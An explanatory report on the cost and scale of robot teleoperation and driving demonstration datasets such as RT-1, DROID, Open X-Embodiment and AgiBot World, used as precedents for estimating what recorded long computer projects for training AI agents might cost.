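# Robot Teleoperation and Self-Driving Data as Precedents for Costly Demonstration Data

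## Demonstration data and why it is scarce for long projects

Demonstration data are recordings of people doing a task, which developers use to train a machine-learning model to do the same task. Robot makers and self-driving companies have had to pay for many of these recordings because neither field started with a supply. Developers of AI agents (language models that work on a computer by taking one action after another) may face a similar shortage. They have an enormous amount of text, but hardly anyone has recorded a person or team carrying out a project over several weeks, including the decisions and mistakes. If agents need records of month-long projects, developers will need to know whether they can buy them, at what price, and how soon. Robotics and driving are natural places to look for answers because companies in both fields have paid for demonstrations by the hour.

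The time horizon is a standard measure of how far agents are from completing a month's work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the 50% time horizon had reached about a working week by November 2026.

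Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, and those hours must all belong to one connected piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. For the same reason, nobody can combine 167 unrelated one-hour recordings into a record of a month-long project.

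### What a demonstration contains

A demonstration holds two things for every moment of a task: what the doer perceived and what the doer did. Robotics researchers have often got both by teleoperation, in which a person works controls that move a robot directly while a computer logs the robot's joints and its camera views. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, gives folding a towel, over and over, as the typical chore. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on quicker robot control, splits a towel fold into four stages for scoring. One attempt from start to finish, which roboticists call an episode, might then look like this, much simplified:

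| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Towel flat, both grippers open above it | Lower the grippers and close them on both sides |
| Both sides held | Carry the edge forward and let go |
| Towel folded once, grippers open | Grasp both sides again |
| Both sides held again | Fold the towel backward |

Real recordings divide the motion into much smaller steps. *XRoboToolkit* (2025) presents a teleoperation system that operators used to fold a small carpet 100 times, taking about 20 seconds each time. The system stored 50 frames a second, so each episode contains roughly 1,000 pairs of observation and action. Each frame holds fourteen joint readings, fourteen position commands and images from three cameras. Some datasets also include verbal descriptions. For example, the garment-folding recordings in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*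 (2026) have labels for the item being handled and for each small movement, such as grasping or laying flat.

Imitation learning turns the pairs into a policy, i.e. a model that takes in an observation and puts out an action. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the procedure. The model receives the robot's state and the camera images from some point in the episode and predicts the next action. The training program compares this with what the operator really did and adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference. Write o_t for the observation at moment t and a_t for the operator's action. One common version then looks for the policy π that minimises

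−Σ log π(a_t | o_t)

over all recorded pairs. The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to the person's actual choices. Nothing in it measures whether the towel ends up folded.

A small amount of demonstration data can be enough for a short task. *XRoboToolkit* used the carpet recordings, about 33 minutes in total, to fine-tune π0, a robot model that had already been pretrained. Pretraining is a model's initial broad training, and fine-tuning is short further training on a small dataset. The resulting policy folded carpets for half an hour without a failure.

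### How small errors compound

A policy can match the demonstrator on nearly every recorded frame and still fail when it runs alone. In training, every observation comes from the demonstrator's own run. Once the policy controls the robot, its last action helps determine what the cameras show next, so only a closed-loop test, in which the policy controls the robot, exposes the problem. For example, if the left gripper closes a centimetre short of a towel's edge, the towel comes up crooked. No demonstrator lifted it that way, so the policy must choose an action for an image unlike any in its training data, and that action is likely to be worse.

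This is compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on it. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met, then over T steps it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average. The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. For the carpet fold, T is about 1,000. At a hypothetical error rate of one frame in 10,000, an average run would contain 0.1 mistakes if mistakes never led to more mistakes, but the bound allows 100. At the same error rate, a task ten times longer has a bound a hundred times higher.

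That is the worst case, and much depends on whether the policy has learned to recover. The carpet-folding policy grasped again when a gripper missed, as the operators had sometimes had to do during recording. Clean demonstrations contain no such recoveries. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of an expert who always drove near the centre of the road, so the model never saw how to get back from the side. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows the same problem. When researchers started an imitation-trained policy close to the road's edge, it drifted off, while a version of the same policy that had practised in simulation steered back.

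Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and the next round of training includes those answers. Where recovery from a mistake takes only a few steps, expected mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T instead of T². The method requires an expert to be available during training. Their tests used a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where corrections took little effort. An expert correcting an agent three weeks into a project would first have to read three weeks of the agent's work.

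In theory, imitation errors can grow faster with task length for robots than for computer agents. A robot's actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with such actions, a smooth, deterministic policy can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physics damps small disturbances. They note that for discrete actions, such as the next word or command, the growth is at most polynomial, and that in some settings the right training loss removes it. They also found that predicting several actions at once helps, as does demonstrating a wide range of situations. Still, a month of work at one action a minute has about 10,000 steps, ten times as many as the carpet fold has frames.

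### Why text was cheap and the rest was not

Developers of language models began with text that other people had already written for other reasons. According to Potter, GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) scraped from the internet. Text is also an unusually convenient record, because each word can serve as the action and the words before it as the observation. A folded towel, by contrast, does not show the joint angles used to fold it. Nie, Liu and Wang write in *Teach and Grow* (2026) that robot evidence of that kind "does not exist until a robot or a simulator is run", so researchers have to organise campaigns to collect it.

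Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the internet data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperation dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of recordings. At the collection rates of the time, he calculated, building a robot dataset of matching size would take 100,000 years. This should not be treated as a forecast, because it assumes that the collection rate stays fixed, although companies can hire more operators, and that a robot needs as much experience as a chatbot needs text.

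People drive all day in every city, but ordinary cars kept no record linking what drivers could see to how they steered and braked. Similarly, video of people using their hands is plentiful, but according to *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Ajoundani, 2026), most of it lacks action labels that fit a particular robot's body, along with any statement of what the task was or how well it went.

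Projects on a computer fall somewhere in between. They leave documents, messages and successive versions of code, but seldom a record of the order in which people looked at things, the plans they dropped after several days, or why they dropped them. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) builds training data from the records that do survive. It took chains of up to five linked pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which other programmers review) from nine software repositories and had a language model, GLM-4.6, redo each chain in order. It kept the attempts whose code came close to what the human programmers had written. Training the same model on 239 of these attempts raised its score on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, by 47% in relative terms.

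People supplied the assignments and the answers, and a model generated the steps in between. The attempts averaged 116 tool calls, far less than a month of work. These attempts are a promising substitute, but they don't capture how the original programmers got from one change to the next, as a project record would.

Agents may not need such records in bulk. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) argues that short recordings teach an agent to carry out operations in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, but not to finish a long, complex task unaided. Yet in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), an agent trained on short examples and then on a selected half of the long ones was more reliable than one trained on all the long ones. Very long examples also taught agents to keep working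 when they didn't need to. Developers who pay for project records should probably expect to discard some, even if all of them are technically sound.

### What a usable hour costs

Prices from different fields only compare if they refer to the same thing. The unit here is the usable hour, an hour of recording that passes quality checks and enters training:

cost per usable hour = (wages + supervision + equipment and site cost per recorded hour) / usable fraction + processing cost per usable hour

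Wages, supervision and equipment are all paid for by the recorded hour, whether or not the recording is usable. In an invented example, an operator earns $20 an hour, a share of a supervisor costs $5, and the robot and its room cost $15, for a total of $40 per recorded hour. If half the recordings are usable, each usable hour costs $80, and checking and labelling raise that to $90. Doing without the robot and the room would save $30 per usable hour, twice their hourly price, because each usable hour takes two hours of recording.

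As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation recordings end up useful for training, partly because the controls are clumsy and the operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching. That fraction is easy to forget and hard to find out. People are also paid for the time between attempts. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) include the effort of supervising and resetting in the cost of real robot experience. A failed attempt may also damage an object.

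A spoiled recording costs more when the task is long. An operator who spoils a carpet fold loses 20 seconds. Suppose each day of a month-long recording has a 5% chance of a fault that ruins the whole record, such as a crashed recorder or a confidential file that nobody can cut out. Only about 34% of the records would survive all 21 working days. A usable hour would then cost about $127 with the same invented figures of $40 and $10, compared with $52 if the developer could discard the bad days and keep the rest.

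These costs are for commissioned data, meaning behaviour that people perform only so that someone can record it. The buyer pays the full wage and gets only the recording, so the cost of even a modest amount of long work adds up. Kwa and colleagues assembled over 800 human attempts at their tasks to measure how long they took. The attempts totalled 2,529 hours, or about fifteen months of full-time work for one person, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

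By-product data are recordings of work or driving that would have happened anyway. The customer or employer has already paid the wages, so they add almost nothing to the cost of the data. If recording equipment costs $2 an hour (an invented figure), nine hours in ten are discarded, and processing still costs $10 per usable hour, then a usable hour costs $30. Goldberg points out that somebody must already be doing the work in a form worth recording. General-purpose robots are not yet at work, so nobody can collect their data, and most industrial robots repeat a few motions that would add little variety. People already finish computer projects every day, but the employer and everyone whose messages appear on the screen would have to agree to the recording.

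How many hours to buy is a separate matter, and researchers approach it with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted one with a term for model size and another for data. Hold the model's size fixed, fold its term into the constant, and what remains is

L(D) = E + B/D^β

L is the model's average prediction error, and D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens for text and in hours or episodes for demonstrations. E is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. B/D^β is the error added by having limited data, where B sets its scale and β sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows. To halve this added error, a developer needs 2^(1/β) times as much data, which is four times as much if β is 0.5 and sixteen times as much if β is 0.25. At a constant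 price per hour, the cost of the data grows by the same factor.

A curve like this describes prediction error, which doesn't reliably show whether a robot will finish a task, because errors compound from step to step. In *HandUMI* (2026), a study of hand-worn grippers, a towel-folding policy trained on 101 episodes failed all 20 attempts, so a buyer who stopped there would have paid for data without getting a working policy. With 562 episodes, the policy succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts.

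For a developer thinking of commissioning project records, the useful facts about each robotics or driving dataset are what an hour of data cost, how fast the hours accumulated, what cheaper source replaced them, and what models failed to learn from them. The replacement can matter more than the hourly cost, because a cheaper source may arrive before an expensive collection has paid for itself. What models failed to learn bears on E, which more hours of the same kind will not lower.

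## Robot data pooled by university and corporate labs

Between 2022 and 2024, robotics researchers tried three ways of getting enough teleoperated episodes to train a general policy. Google recorded its own episodes on a fleet of identical robots. Another group merged datasets that labs already had. In the third approach, 13 institutions built copies of one robot and recorded with them for a year. The researchers reported episodes and months rather than wages, so their work is better evidence of how fast data accumulates than of what an hour of it costs.

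### Google's robot fleet

In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a policy of the same name on about 130,000 episodes that operators recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. Each robot had one arm on a wheeled base and worked in a mock-up of part of an office kitchen. It drove itself to its station at the start of each episode. Software sampled an instruction, such as "place water bottle upright", and a random change to the scene, and the robot relayed both to the operator. The operator, who had to be within sight of the robot, controlled it with two virtual-reality remotes.

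That comes to 10,000 episodes per robot, or about 19 per calendar day and 28 per working day. Brohan and colleagues say people carry out these instructions in two to four seconds. Even at ten seconds each, 28 episodes take less than five minutes, so the speed of the arm can't have been the main limit. Most of the day must have gone to rearranging scenes, driving to stations, failed attempts, and waiting for an operator. Brohan and colleagues credit 16 people with data collection and evaluation combined, and the evaluation alone took more than 3,000 trials. They also added tasks gradually, so the fleet probably did not record at full pace from the first month.

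The finished policy carried out 97% of more than 200 instructions from its training set, and 76% of instructions that combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways. Brohan and colleagues then retrained it on less data to see whether the number of episodes or the variety of tasks mattered more. When they removed about half of the episodes but kept every task, average success in unfamiliar conditions fell from 73% to 50%. When they removed a quarter of the tasks, which held only 3% of the episodes, it fell nearly as far, to 54%. If the same holds for project records, a developer should buy recordings of many different projects before buying a second recording of any of them.

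The RT-1 team also completed long tasks with a policy trained on operators' demonstrations of single steps. SayCan, a planner built on a language model, broke a request such as clearing a table into an ordered list of about ten steps, and RT-1 carried out each one. Together they completed 67% of these tasks in each of two real kitchens. This is close to the expected rate for a policy that succeeds at 97% of single steps, which would complete ten in a row about 74% of the time if failures were independent.

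A university lab can collect data on a similar scale with much cheaper equipment. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes 60,096 episodes from a robot set-up that costs about $4,000. People recorded 50,365 of them with a virtual-reality controller, and a simple pick-and-place script produced the rest. To save time, collectors did not put objects back between episodes and left crowd workers to describe the episodes later. Every 50 episodes, the collector swapped the objects and moved the cameras. Even ten such robots would cost less than a dollar per episode, so nearly all of the expense must have been people's time.

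Walke and colleagues also asked a second institution to build the same robot and run their policies there without collecting new data. On three tasks, with ten trials each, a policy with RT-1's architecture succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 47% in the original lab. The success rate of a simpler policy, which was given an image of the goal, fell from 30% to 13%. Policies trained on one lab's data can evidently work in another lab with the same robot, although differences in cameras and lighting still make them less successful.

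### How researchers made a DROID episode

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports 76,000 successful episodes, about 350 hours in total, which 50 people recorded over 12 months at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. The team built 18 copies of the same set-up: a Franka Panda arm on a wheeled, height-adjustable desk, with two cameras on tripods and a third on the arm's wrist. Collectors steered the arm and gripper with the hand controllers of a Meta Quest 2 headset, while a computer logged the data 15 times a second.

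At the start of each session, the collector wheeled the desk somewhere new, such as another corner of a kitchen, aimed the cameras, and calibrated them with a checkerboard. The collector then entered every task that the scene allowed into a program on the attached laptop. The program picked one at random for each episode, which kept people from repeating the easiest task or always reaching for the nearest object. It also occasionally suggested a change, such as different lighting or an extra item on the table. The collector marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and moved the desk again after up to 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of recording.

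After collection, crowd workers wrote up to three descriptions of each episode. The researchers also checked 2,080 scene labels for duplicates and ended with 564 distinct scenes. They published about 16,000 failed attempts too, but did not count them in the 76,000, so about 83% of attempts succeeded. That rate is high, but it doesn't account for the time people spent moving desks and calibrating cameras.

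DROID's rate of collection was

350 hours / (13 institutions × 12 months) ≈ 2.2 hours per institution per month

The average collector produced seven hours of finished data in the year, less than one working day. Part of the reason is that collectors had to keep changing scenes to get variety. At 20 minutes per scene, 350 hours required at least 1,050 set-ups. The collectors were also co-authors of the paper, and several were engineers or lab leaders on the project. The team built its 18 robots during the project, so some must have been unavailable in the early months. The figure of 2.2 hours is what researchers managed alongside other work, and a full-time crew could have recorded far more.

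Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *HumanScale* that a robot needs a trained operator for the whole of each recording, so the volume of data grows only linearly with the fleet and the budget. Recording a project on a computer would also take a worker's full time, but nobody would have to move equipment to a new kitchen every 20 minutes.

### Which policies gained from other labs' robots

Pooling existing data avoids the wait for new recordings. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 labs into a collection of more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. The labs had already paid for the recordings to run their own experiments, so the recordings were close to by-product data for anyone who trained on the merged set.

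O'Neill and colleagues trained models on data from nine kinds of robot arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots to test whether a policy learns anything from robots unlike its own. They trained the smaller model, RT-1-X, on the pooled data using the same architecture as RT-1. They compared it with the policy each dataset's creators built and with an RT-1 model trained on that dataset alone.

Labs with little data gained most from pooling. RT-1-X beat the creators' own policy on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. Where a lab already had a large dataset, the same model did worse with pooled data. RT-2-X, in the last column below, is a 55-billion-parameter model first trained on images and text from the web.

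| Test | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Bridge tasks at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Six skills on Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues attribute RT-1-X's losses to its size, saying that a model with 35 million parameters could not fit so much varied data. The large model recovered the lost performance, but it clearly beat the single-dataset policy in only one of the three tests. That gain may be partly due to the web data, which the smaller models did not have.

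A better test kept the large model fixed and changed only the robot data. O'Neill and colleagues asked Google's robot to perform skills that appear in the Bridge data, recorded on a different arm, but not in Google's own. The model succeeded 27.3% of the time when trained on Google's data alone, 75.8% with the pooled data, and 42.8% when the researchers removed the Bridge episodes from the pool. Much of the benefit therefore came from one dataset that contained the missing skills. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, pooling made almost no difference (62% without it and 61% with it). Web pretraining was essential, since a five-billion-parameter version of the model scored 0% on the Bridge skills without it and over 40% with it.

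Brohan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with two robots. They added 209,000 episodes of a Kuka arm grasping objects in a bin to RT-1's training data. The success rate for bin-picking on Google's robot rose from 22% to 39%, while success on its usual tasks fell by only two percentage points. A policy trained on the Kuka episodes alone never succeeded on Google's robot. Other robots' data could extend what a policy could do, but the policy still needed demonstrations from the robot it controlled.

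Khazatsky and colleagues later compared the two approaches to pooling. For each of six tasks, such as closing a waffle maker or cooking lentils, they recorded 50 to 150 demonstrations and trained one policy on those alone. They trained two more on batches that were half task demonstrations and half data from either DROID or Open X-Embodiment. The DROID version beat the next best by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions, and by 17 when the researchers added distracting objects or changed the item the robot had to handle. But every test used DROID's own robot design, so some of that lead may come from matching hardware.

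Another of their experiments removes this doubt. It compared a policy trained on 7,362 episodes from just 20 DROID scenes with one trained on the same number from across the whole dataset, all recorded on the same type of robot. The policy trained on the more varied set did better in changed conditions. The hours spent moving desks had a benefit that more recording in the same 20 scenes would not have had.

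### What merging datasets costs

A merged dataset needs a common format, but an action means different things on different robots. O'Neill and colleagues converted every action to seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. They did not align the axes between labs, and the numbers could be positions or velocities, depending on how each lab had controlled its robot. The same seven numbers could therefore move one arm forward and another sideways, so the model has to infer from the image which robot it is controlling.

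The datasets also differ in control rate, with five actions per second in BridgeData V2 and 15 in DROID. The policies in the DROID tests predicted 16 actions at a time, which is about one second of movement at DROID's rate but more than three seconds at BridgeData V2's. If the actions are changes in position, each one must also be larger at a slower rate to produce the same speed.

The cameras also differed. O'Neill and colleagues kept one view from each dataset and resized it, but the angles and lenses still varied widely. Missing information is harder to repair. The Kuka recordings didn't name the objects, so Brohan and colleagues labelled every episode "pick anything". They also filled in zeros for two rotations that the Kuka data lacked. Companies that pooled records of computer work could face a similar problem if, for example, one had logged every keystroke and another had kept only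 saved files. Converting the files to a common format would not restore the steps that the second company never logged.

Pooling also produces less variety than one would expect from the number of episodes. Khazatsky and colleagues counted about 300 scenes in Open X-Embodiment, fewer than DROID's 564, although Open X-Embodiment had more than ten times as many episodes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) reports measurements showing little variety within each component dataset and wide gaps between them. By these measurements, even DROID was far less varied than the datasets used to train vision models.

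Such gaps let a policy take shortcuts. Suppose one lab always films from the left and picks up cups, while another always films from the right and opens drawers. A policy can then predict the correct movement from the camera angle and ignore the instruction, so it will fail when asked to open a drawer filmed from the left. Walke and colleagues had tried to prevent this in their own dataset by recording many tasks in each scene, so that the image alone did not reveal the task. Labs that pool 60 existing datasets cannot add this safeguard because the demonstrations have already been recorded.

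### What later models keep

Developers in 2025 and 2026 still used these recordings, but selectively. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 11,000 hours from nine open sources. From Open X-Embodiment, its developers used only RT-1's data, Bridge and an older Google dataset called BC-Z, about 600 hours in total. Ma and colleagues put the full collection at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 hours, so the developers left out at least 70% of it. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a selected mixture from the collection alongside newer recordings of two-armed and humanoid robots.

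Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* why developers are selective about pooled data. They found Open X-Embodiment hard to use because its quality varies widely and its descriptions and action formats contain errors. They considered the DROID and Bridge recordings high quality, but noted that most of the tasks consist of picking something up and putting it down in a single step. More recordings of such tasks would do little to help a developer train a robot to fold a box.

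The two single-robot datasets, Bridge and RT-1, are still in use. *H-VLA* (2026) trained on all of the roughly 60,000 Bridge episodes, after correcting some of the camera measurements, and on the 87,000 episodes in its version of RT-1. Both datasets are also standard training sets for simulated tests of robot policies, as in *MemoryVLA* (2025). *OSCAR* (2026) used DROID for a different purpose, to train a world model that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given action. Careful records can thus remain useful beyond their original purpose, which makes a high price per hour easier to justify.

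The public supply has since grown well beyond these early efforts. AgiBot World, with 2,976 hours, and the 3,553-hour dataset from Allshire and colleagues are each more than eight times the size of DROID. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot data comes to about 20,000 hours on the most generous count. Such totals may include simulated data. *RoboAtom* (2026), for example, combines 16 sources into 16,882 hours, of which only about 9,375 come from real robots. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) suggests that new recordings now add more value through unusual kinds of physical contact and detailed labels than through their number.

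At 167 hours to a working month, 20,000 hours is about ten years of one person's full-time work, which a company with a few hundred employees could easily supply. But the episodes in *RoboAtom*'s collection last from a few seconds to several minutes, so even the longest are much shorter than a working day.

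## Paid teleoperation on an industrial scale

DROID's collectors recorded a few hours each over a year, alongside their other work. Robotics companies have since hired operators to record demonstrations full-time. Their data-collection sites show what an hour of this work costs, although the companies publish robot counts and hours more readily than wages.

### Inside a data factory

AgiBot, a humanoid-robot maker in Shanghai, runs one of the best-documented sites. According to Gulf Today's *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025), a Reuters report, 200 people operate about 100 robots there for 17 hours a day, repeatedly folding T-shirts, making sandwiches and opening doors. Those numbers are consistent with two shifts of eight and a half hours, with one operator per robot. The Shanghai authorities provide the building rent-free.

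*AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), the paper on the company's public dataset, describes a 4,000-square-metre facility with mock homes, shops, restaurants, offices and factories. Before recording a task in bulk, staff try it and write a standard for a good attempt. An operator then arranges the scene and performs the task, using virtual-reality controls or a motion-capture system that tracks individual fingers. After an automatic check for missing frames, annotators compare each episode with the standard and describe its steps.

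AgiBot's team also trained policies on small batches to find faults in the recordings. One policy paused for a long time before it moved, and annotators had already noticed too much idle time in the data. The team changed its instructions to operators and cut the idle frames.

American operators do similar work. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, a 2026 story that first ran in the Los Angeles Times, describes Fernando Flores, who repeats a single coffee-pouring task for up to eight hours a day. He works for Encord, a San Francisco company that sells recordings to robot developers. Flores steers a pair of robot arms to lift the pot, pour, and put the pot back. Then he checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand, and starts again, hundreds of times. He also moves the mug and changes what is on the counter to vary the task.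 At another station, a colleague scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, then uses the arms to put everything away. Encord pays her to scatter the objects too, although robots learn only from the tidying.

Flores deletes an attempt when he spills. He says that more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds make a recording bad data. AgiBot kept some flawed attempts. When an operator dropped something, recovered and finished the task, annotators marked the time and cause of the error. Such episodes make up about 1% of the dataset, but they show a policy how to recover from errors.

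The reports on AgiBot and Encord give no figures for staff turnover, though Flores says the repetition can cause discomfort. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, contains a hint about turnover. For one test, the company picked ten operators from the top 2% by experience, which implies a pool of at least 500. The ten averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, or less than ten full-time weeks. Operators may leave quickly or work part-time, or the company may have hired most of them recently.

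Operators improve with practice, so turnover would make usable data more expensive. When Allshire and colleagues prepared recordings of T-shirt folding to train a model, they discarded the first half of each operator's episodes. At that rate, a company that replaces its operators every month would throw away two weeks of each one's work. Training helps new operators start at a higher level. In a 12-person study in *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), those who first completed a short course of practice tasks restarted fewer attempts and finished faster.

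### What robots learned from thousands of hours

AgiBot World contains just over a million episodes across 217 tasks, totaling 2,976 hours. That averages about 11 seconds per episode, but *AgiBot World Colosseo* gives about 30 seconds as typical. Some of the million may be parts of longer episodes. Either way, the hours are more useful for estimating cost.

Policies pretrained on AgiBot World performed 30% better on average than policies pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. Pretraining on a subset with a tenth as many hours as Open X-Embodiment still gave an 18% advantage. The facility's standard robots and checks may explain much of this, so hours of data from a well-run site can be more useful than hours pooled from many labs. But AgiBot's partners ran the comparison, and a dataset recorded on the robot under test has an advantage.

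The dataset from Allshire and colleagues is larger, at 3,553 hours, and was collected with much cheaper equipment. Each station has two small arms on a table and costs about $8,000, compared with $30,000 for AgiBot's robot. Operators made 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, such as packing a school bag, tying shoelaces and getting a credit card out of a wallet. Recordings average 95 seconds, and some last nearly eight minutes. White walls surround each table on three sides, so operators, unlike DROID's collectors, did not have to move equipment between rooms. The recordings therefore show fewer kinds of background, though many of the policies also worked outside the walls.

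Allshire and colleagues trained policies for four fiddly tasks: taking cards from a wallet, sorting Lego, capping a pen and unscrewing a bottle. For each task they compared a policy trained from scratch with two pretrained policies, one using the public 3,500 hours and the other an internal collection of 7,000 hours. Performance rose with the amount of pretraining data on all four tasks. More data therefore still helped beyond 3,500 hours, although some of the gain may come from the different contents of the larger collection.

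The team also compared several measures of prediction error with the robots' actual performance. Validation loss, the model's loss on recordings kept out of training, had no significant relationship with success on real robots. For one model, it began to rise while the robot was still improving. The distance between predicted and recorded movements was a better guide. A developer who plots a scaling law using validation loss could therefore stop buying demonstrations too early.

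Operators differ a great deal, even at the same site. One operator folded a T-shirt in 59 seconds on average, while another took 205 seconds and folded less neatly. A policy trained only on the better operator's data completed two of ten trials, compared with four for a policy trained on everyone's. Allshire and colleagues then trained on all the data with the operator's identity added to each instruction, and this policy completed eight of ten trials when they asked for the better operator's style. Ten trials give only a rough measure, but the method costs almost nothing if the company has noted who made each recording. Buyers of project records could do the same by recording who did each piece of work.

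### The price of a usable hour

Neither AgiBot nor Encord has published estimates of wages or the usable fraction, both of which the cost formula from the first section requires. Here the usable fraction is calculated over every hour on an operator's timesheet, so both resets and rejected attempts lower it.

AgiBot's output gives a rough idea of that fraction. KrASIA's *Inside Agibot's Shanghai center, robots learn to master tasks in human-like ways* reports 30,000 to 50,000 "data points" a day from nearly 100 robots. If a data point is a 30-second episode, the site records about 250 to 420 hours in 1,700 robot-hours, or 15% to 25%. With 11-second episodes, the fraction is 5% to 9%. The estimates below use 25% and also show the effect of lower and higher fractions.

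The low-wage site resembles AgiBot's. The high-wage site is a hypothetical American one that uses the $8,000 stations for a single shift.

| Cost | Low-wage site | High-wage site | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, per hour | $6 | $36 | Assumed |
| Supervision, per hour | $1 | $6 | Assumed |
| Robot, per hour | $2 | $1 | Reported prices and Shanghai hours; assumed three-year life |
| Rent, per hour | $0 | $4 | Reported free in Shanghai; assumed in America |
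| Upkeep and power, per hour | $1 | $1 | Assumed |
| **Total per paid hour** | **$10** | **$48** | |
| Checking and labelling, per usable hour | $12 | $72 | Assumed two hours of work at the operator's wage |
| **Usable hour, 10% usable** | **$112** | **$552** | |
| **Usable hour, 25% usable** | **$52** | **$264** | |
| **Usable hour, 50% usable** | **$32** | **$168** | |

The robot costs are based on an assumed 300 working days a year in Shanghai and 250 eight-hour days in America. The American rent is based on an assumed $200 per square metre a year, with 40 square metres per robot as at AgiBot's facility.

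At 25% usable, the low-wage calculation is

$10 / 0.25 + $12 = $52

and the high-wage calculation is

$48 / 0.25 + $72 = $264

At these rates, AgiBot World's 2,976 hours would cost about $155,000 to record at the low-wage site and $786,000 at the high-wage one. The public dataset from Allshire and colleagues includes 269 hours of T-shirt folding, which would cost $71,000 at the high-wage rate. A well-funded company can easily afford these sums, even if the estimates are several times too low.

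These estimates may well be too low. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour, almost four times the high-wage estimate. That is a maximum price and includes any profit, so it doesn't establish the cost. It could also reflect difficult tasks or little of the paid time being usable. With the same wages and rent, a usable hour would cost $1,000 if operators produced only about three usable minutes per paid hour.

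Cheaper robots or lower wages reduce the hourly cost, but the total still grows in proportion to the hours, because a company can write its software and task instructions once but has to pay an operator for every hour. Potter thinks this expense is probably the biggest drawback of teleoperation. Even at $52 an hour, the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's estimate would cost about $46 billion.

### Cheaper equipment and cheaper operators

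Pay for operators, supervisors and annotators makes up 77% of the low-wage estimate and 91% of the high-wage one, so cheaper robots can save only a little. Replacing a $30,000 robot with an $8,000 station would save about $6 per usable hour at the low-wage site and $15 at the high-wage site. Free premises save AgiBot about $6 per usable hour compared with paying the assumed American rent. The Miami Herald counts more than 40 state-owned data-collection sites in China, but even generous public support for buildings would not cover most of the cost.

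Moving the operators abroad makes a larger difference. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robot arms near Boston, which people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston control remotely. Someone on site still has to reset the table between attempts. Suppose operators abroad and annotators earn $6 an hour, one local assistant earning $36 an hour resets four stations, and equipment and rent cost the same as at the American site. A usable hour would then cost about $100, compared with $264 for an all-American staff. Records of computer work would be easier to collect this way because nobody has to reset a table, but a buyer would still need people with the right professional skills.

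Agarwal and colleagues removed the physical robot as well. Their platform, COBALT, lets people control simulated robots over the internet by moving a smartphone. More than 50 inexperienced operators in nine countries used it over five days. Their sessions and a small user study produced 7,510 demonstrations, totaling 50.6 hours. DROID took a year to collect about seven times as many hours, although on real robots.

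The platform cuts computing costs by letting several people share one graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that computing costs $1.92 per 1,000 demonstrations with four users, down from $7.67 with one. Neither figure includes wages. At their assumed rate of 120 demonstrations per person per hour, 1,000 demonstrations take more than eight hours of work, which would cost $50 at $6 an hour. Sharing the processor saves only about a tenth of that. The assumed rate is optimistic for long tasks because the average kitchen demonstration lasted 48 seconds, so 120 of them would take more than an hour and a half.

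Simulation probably saves more by shortening resets, because a computer can put every object back at once. The team gave up some of this benefit by training only on the half of the demonstrations with the shorter paths, which doubles the wage cost of each demonstration used. The discarded half may still be useful for other purposes.

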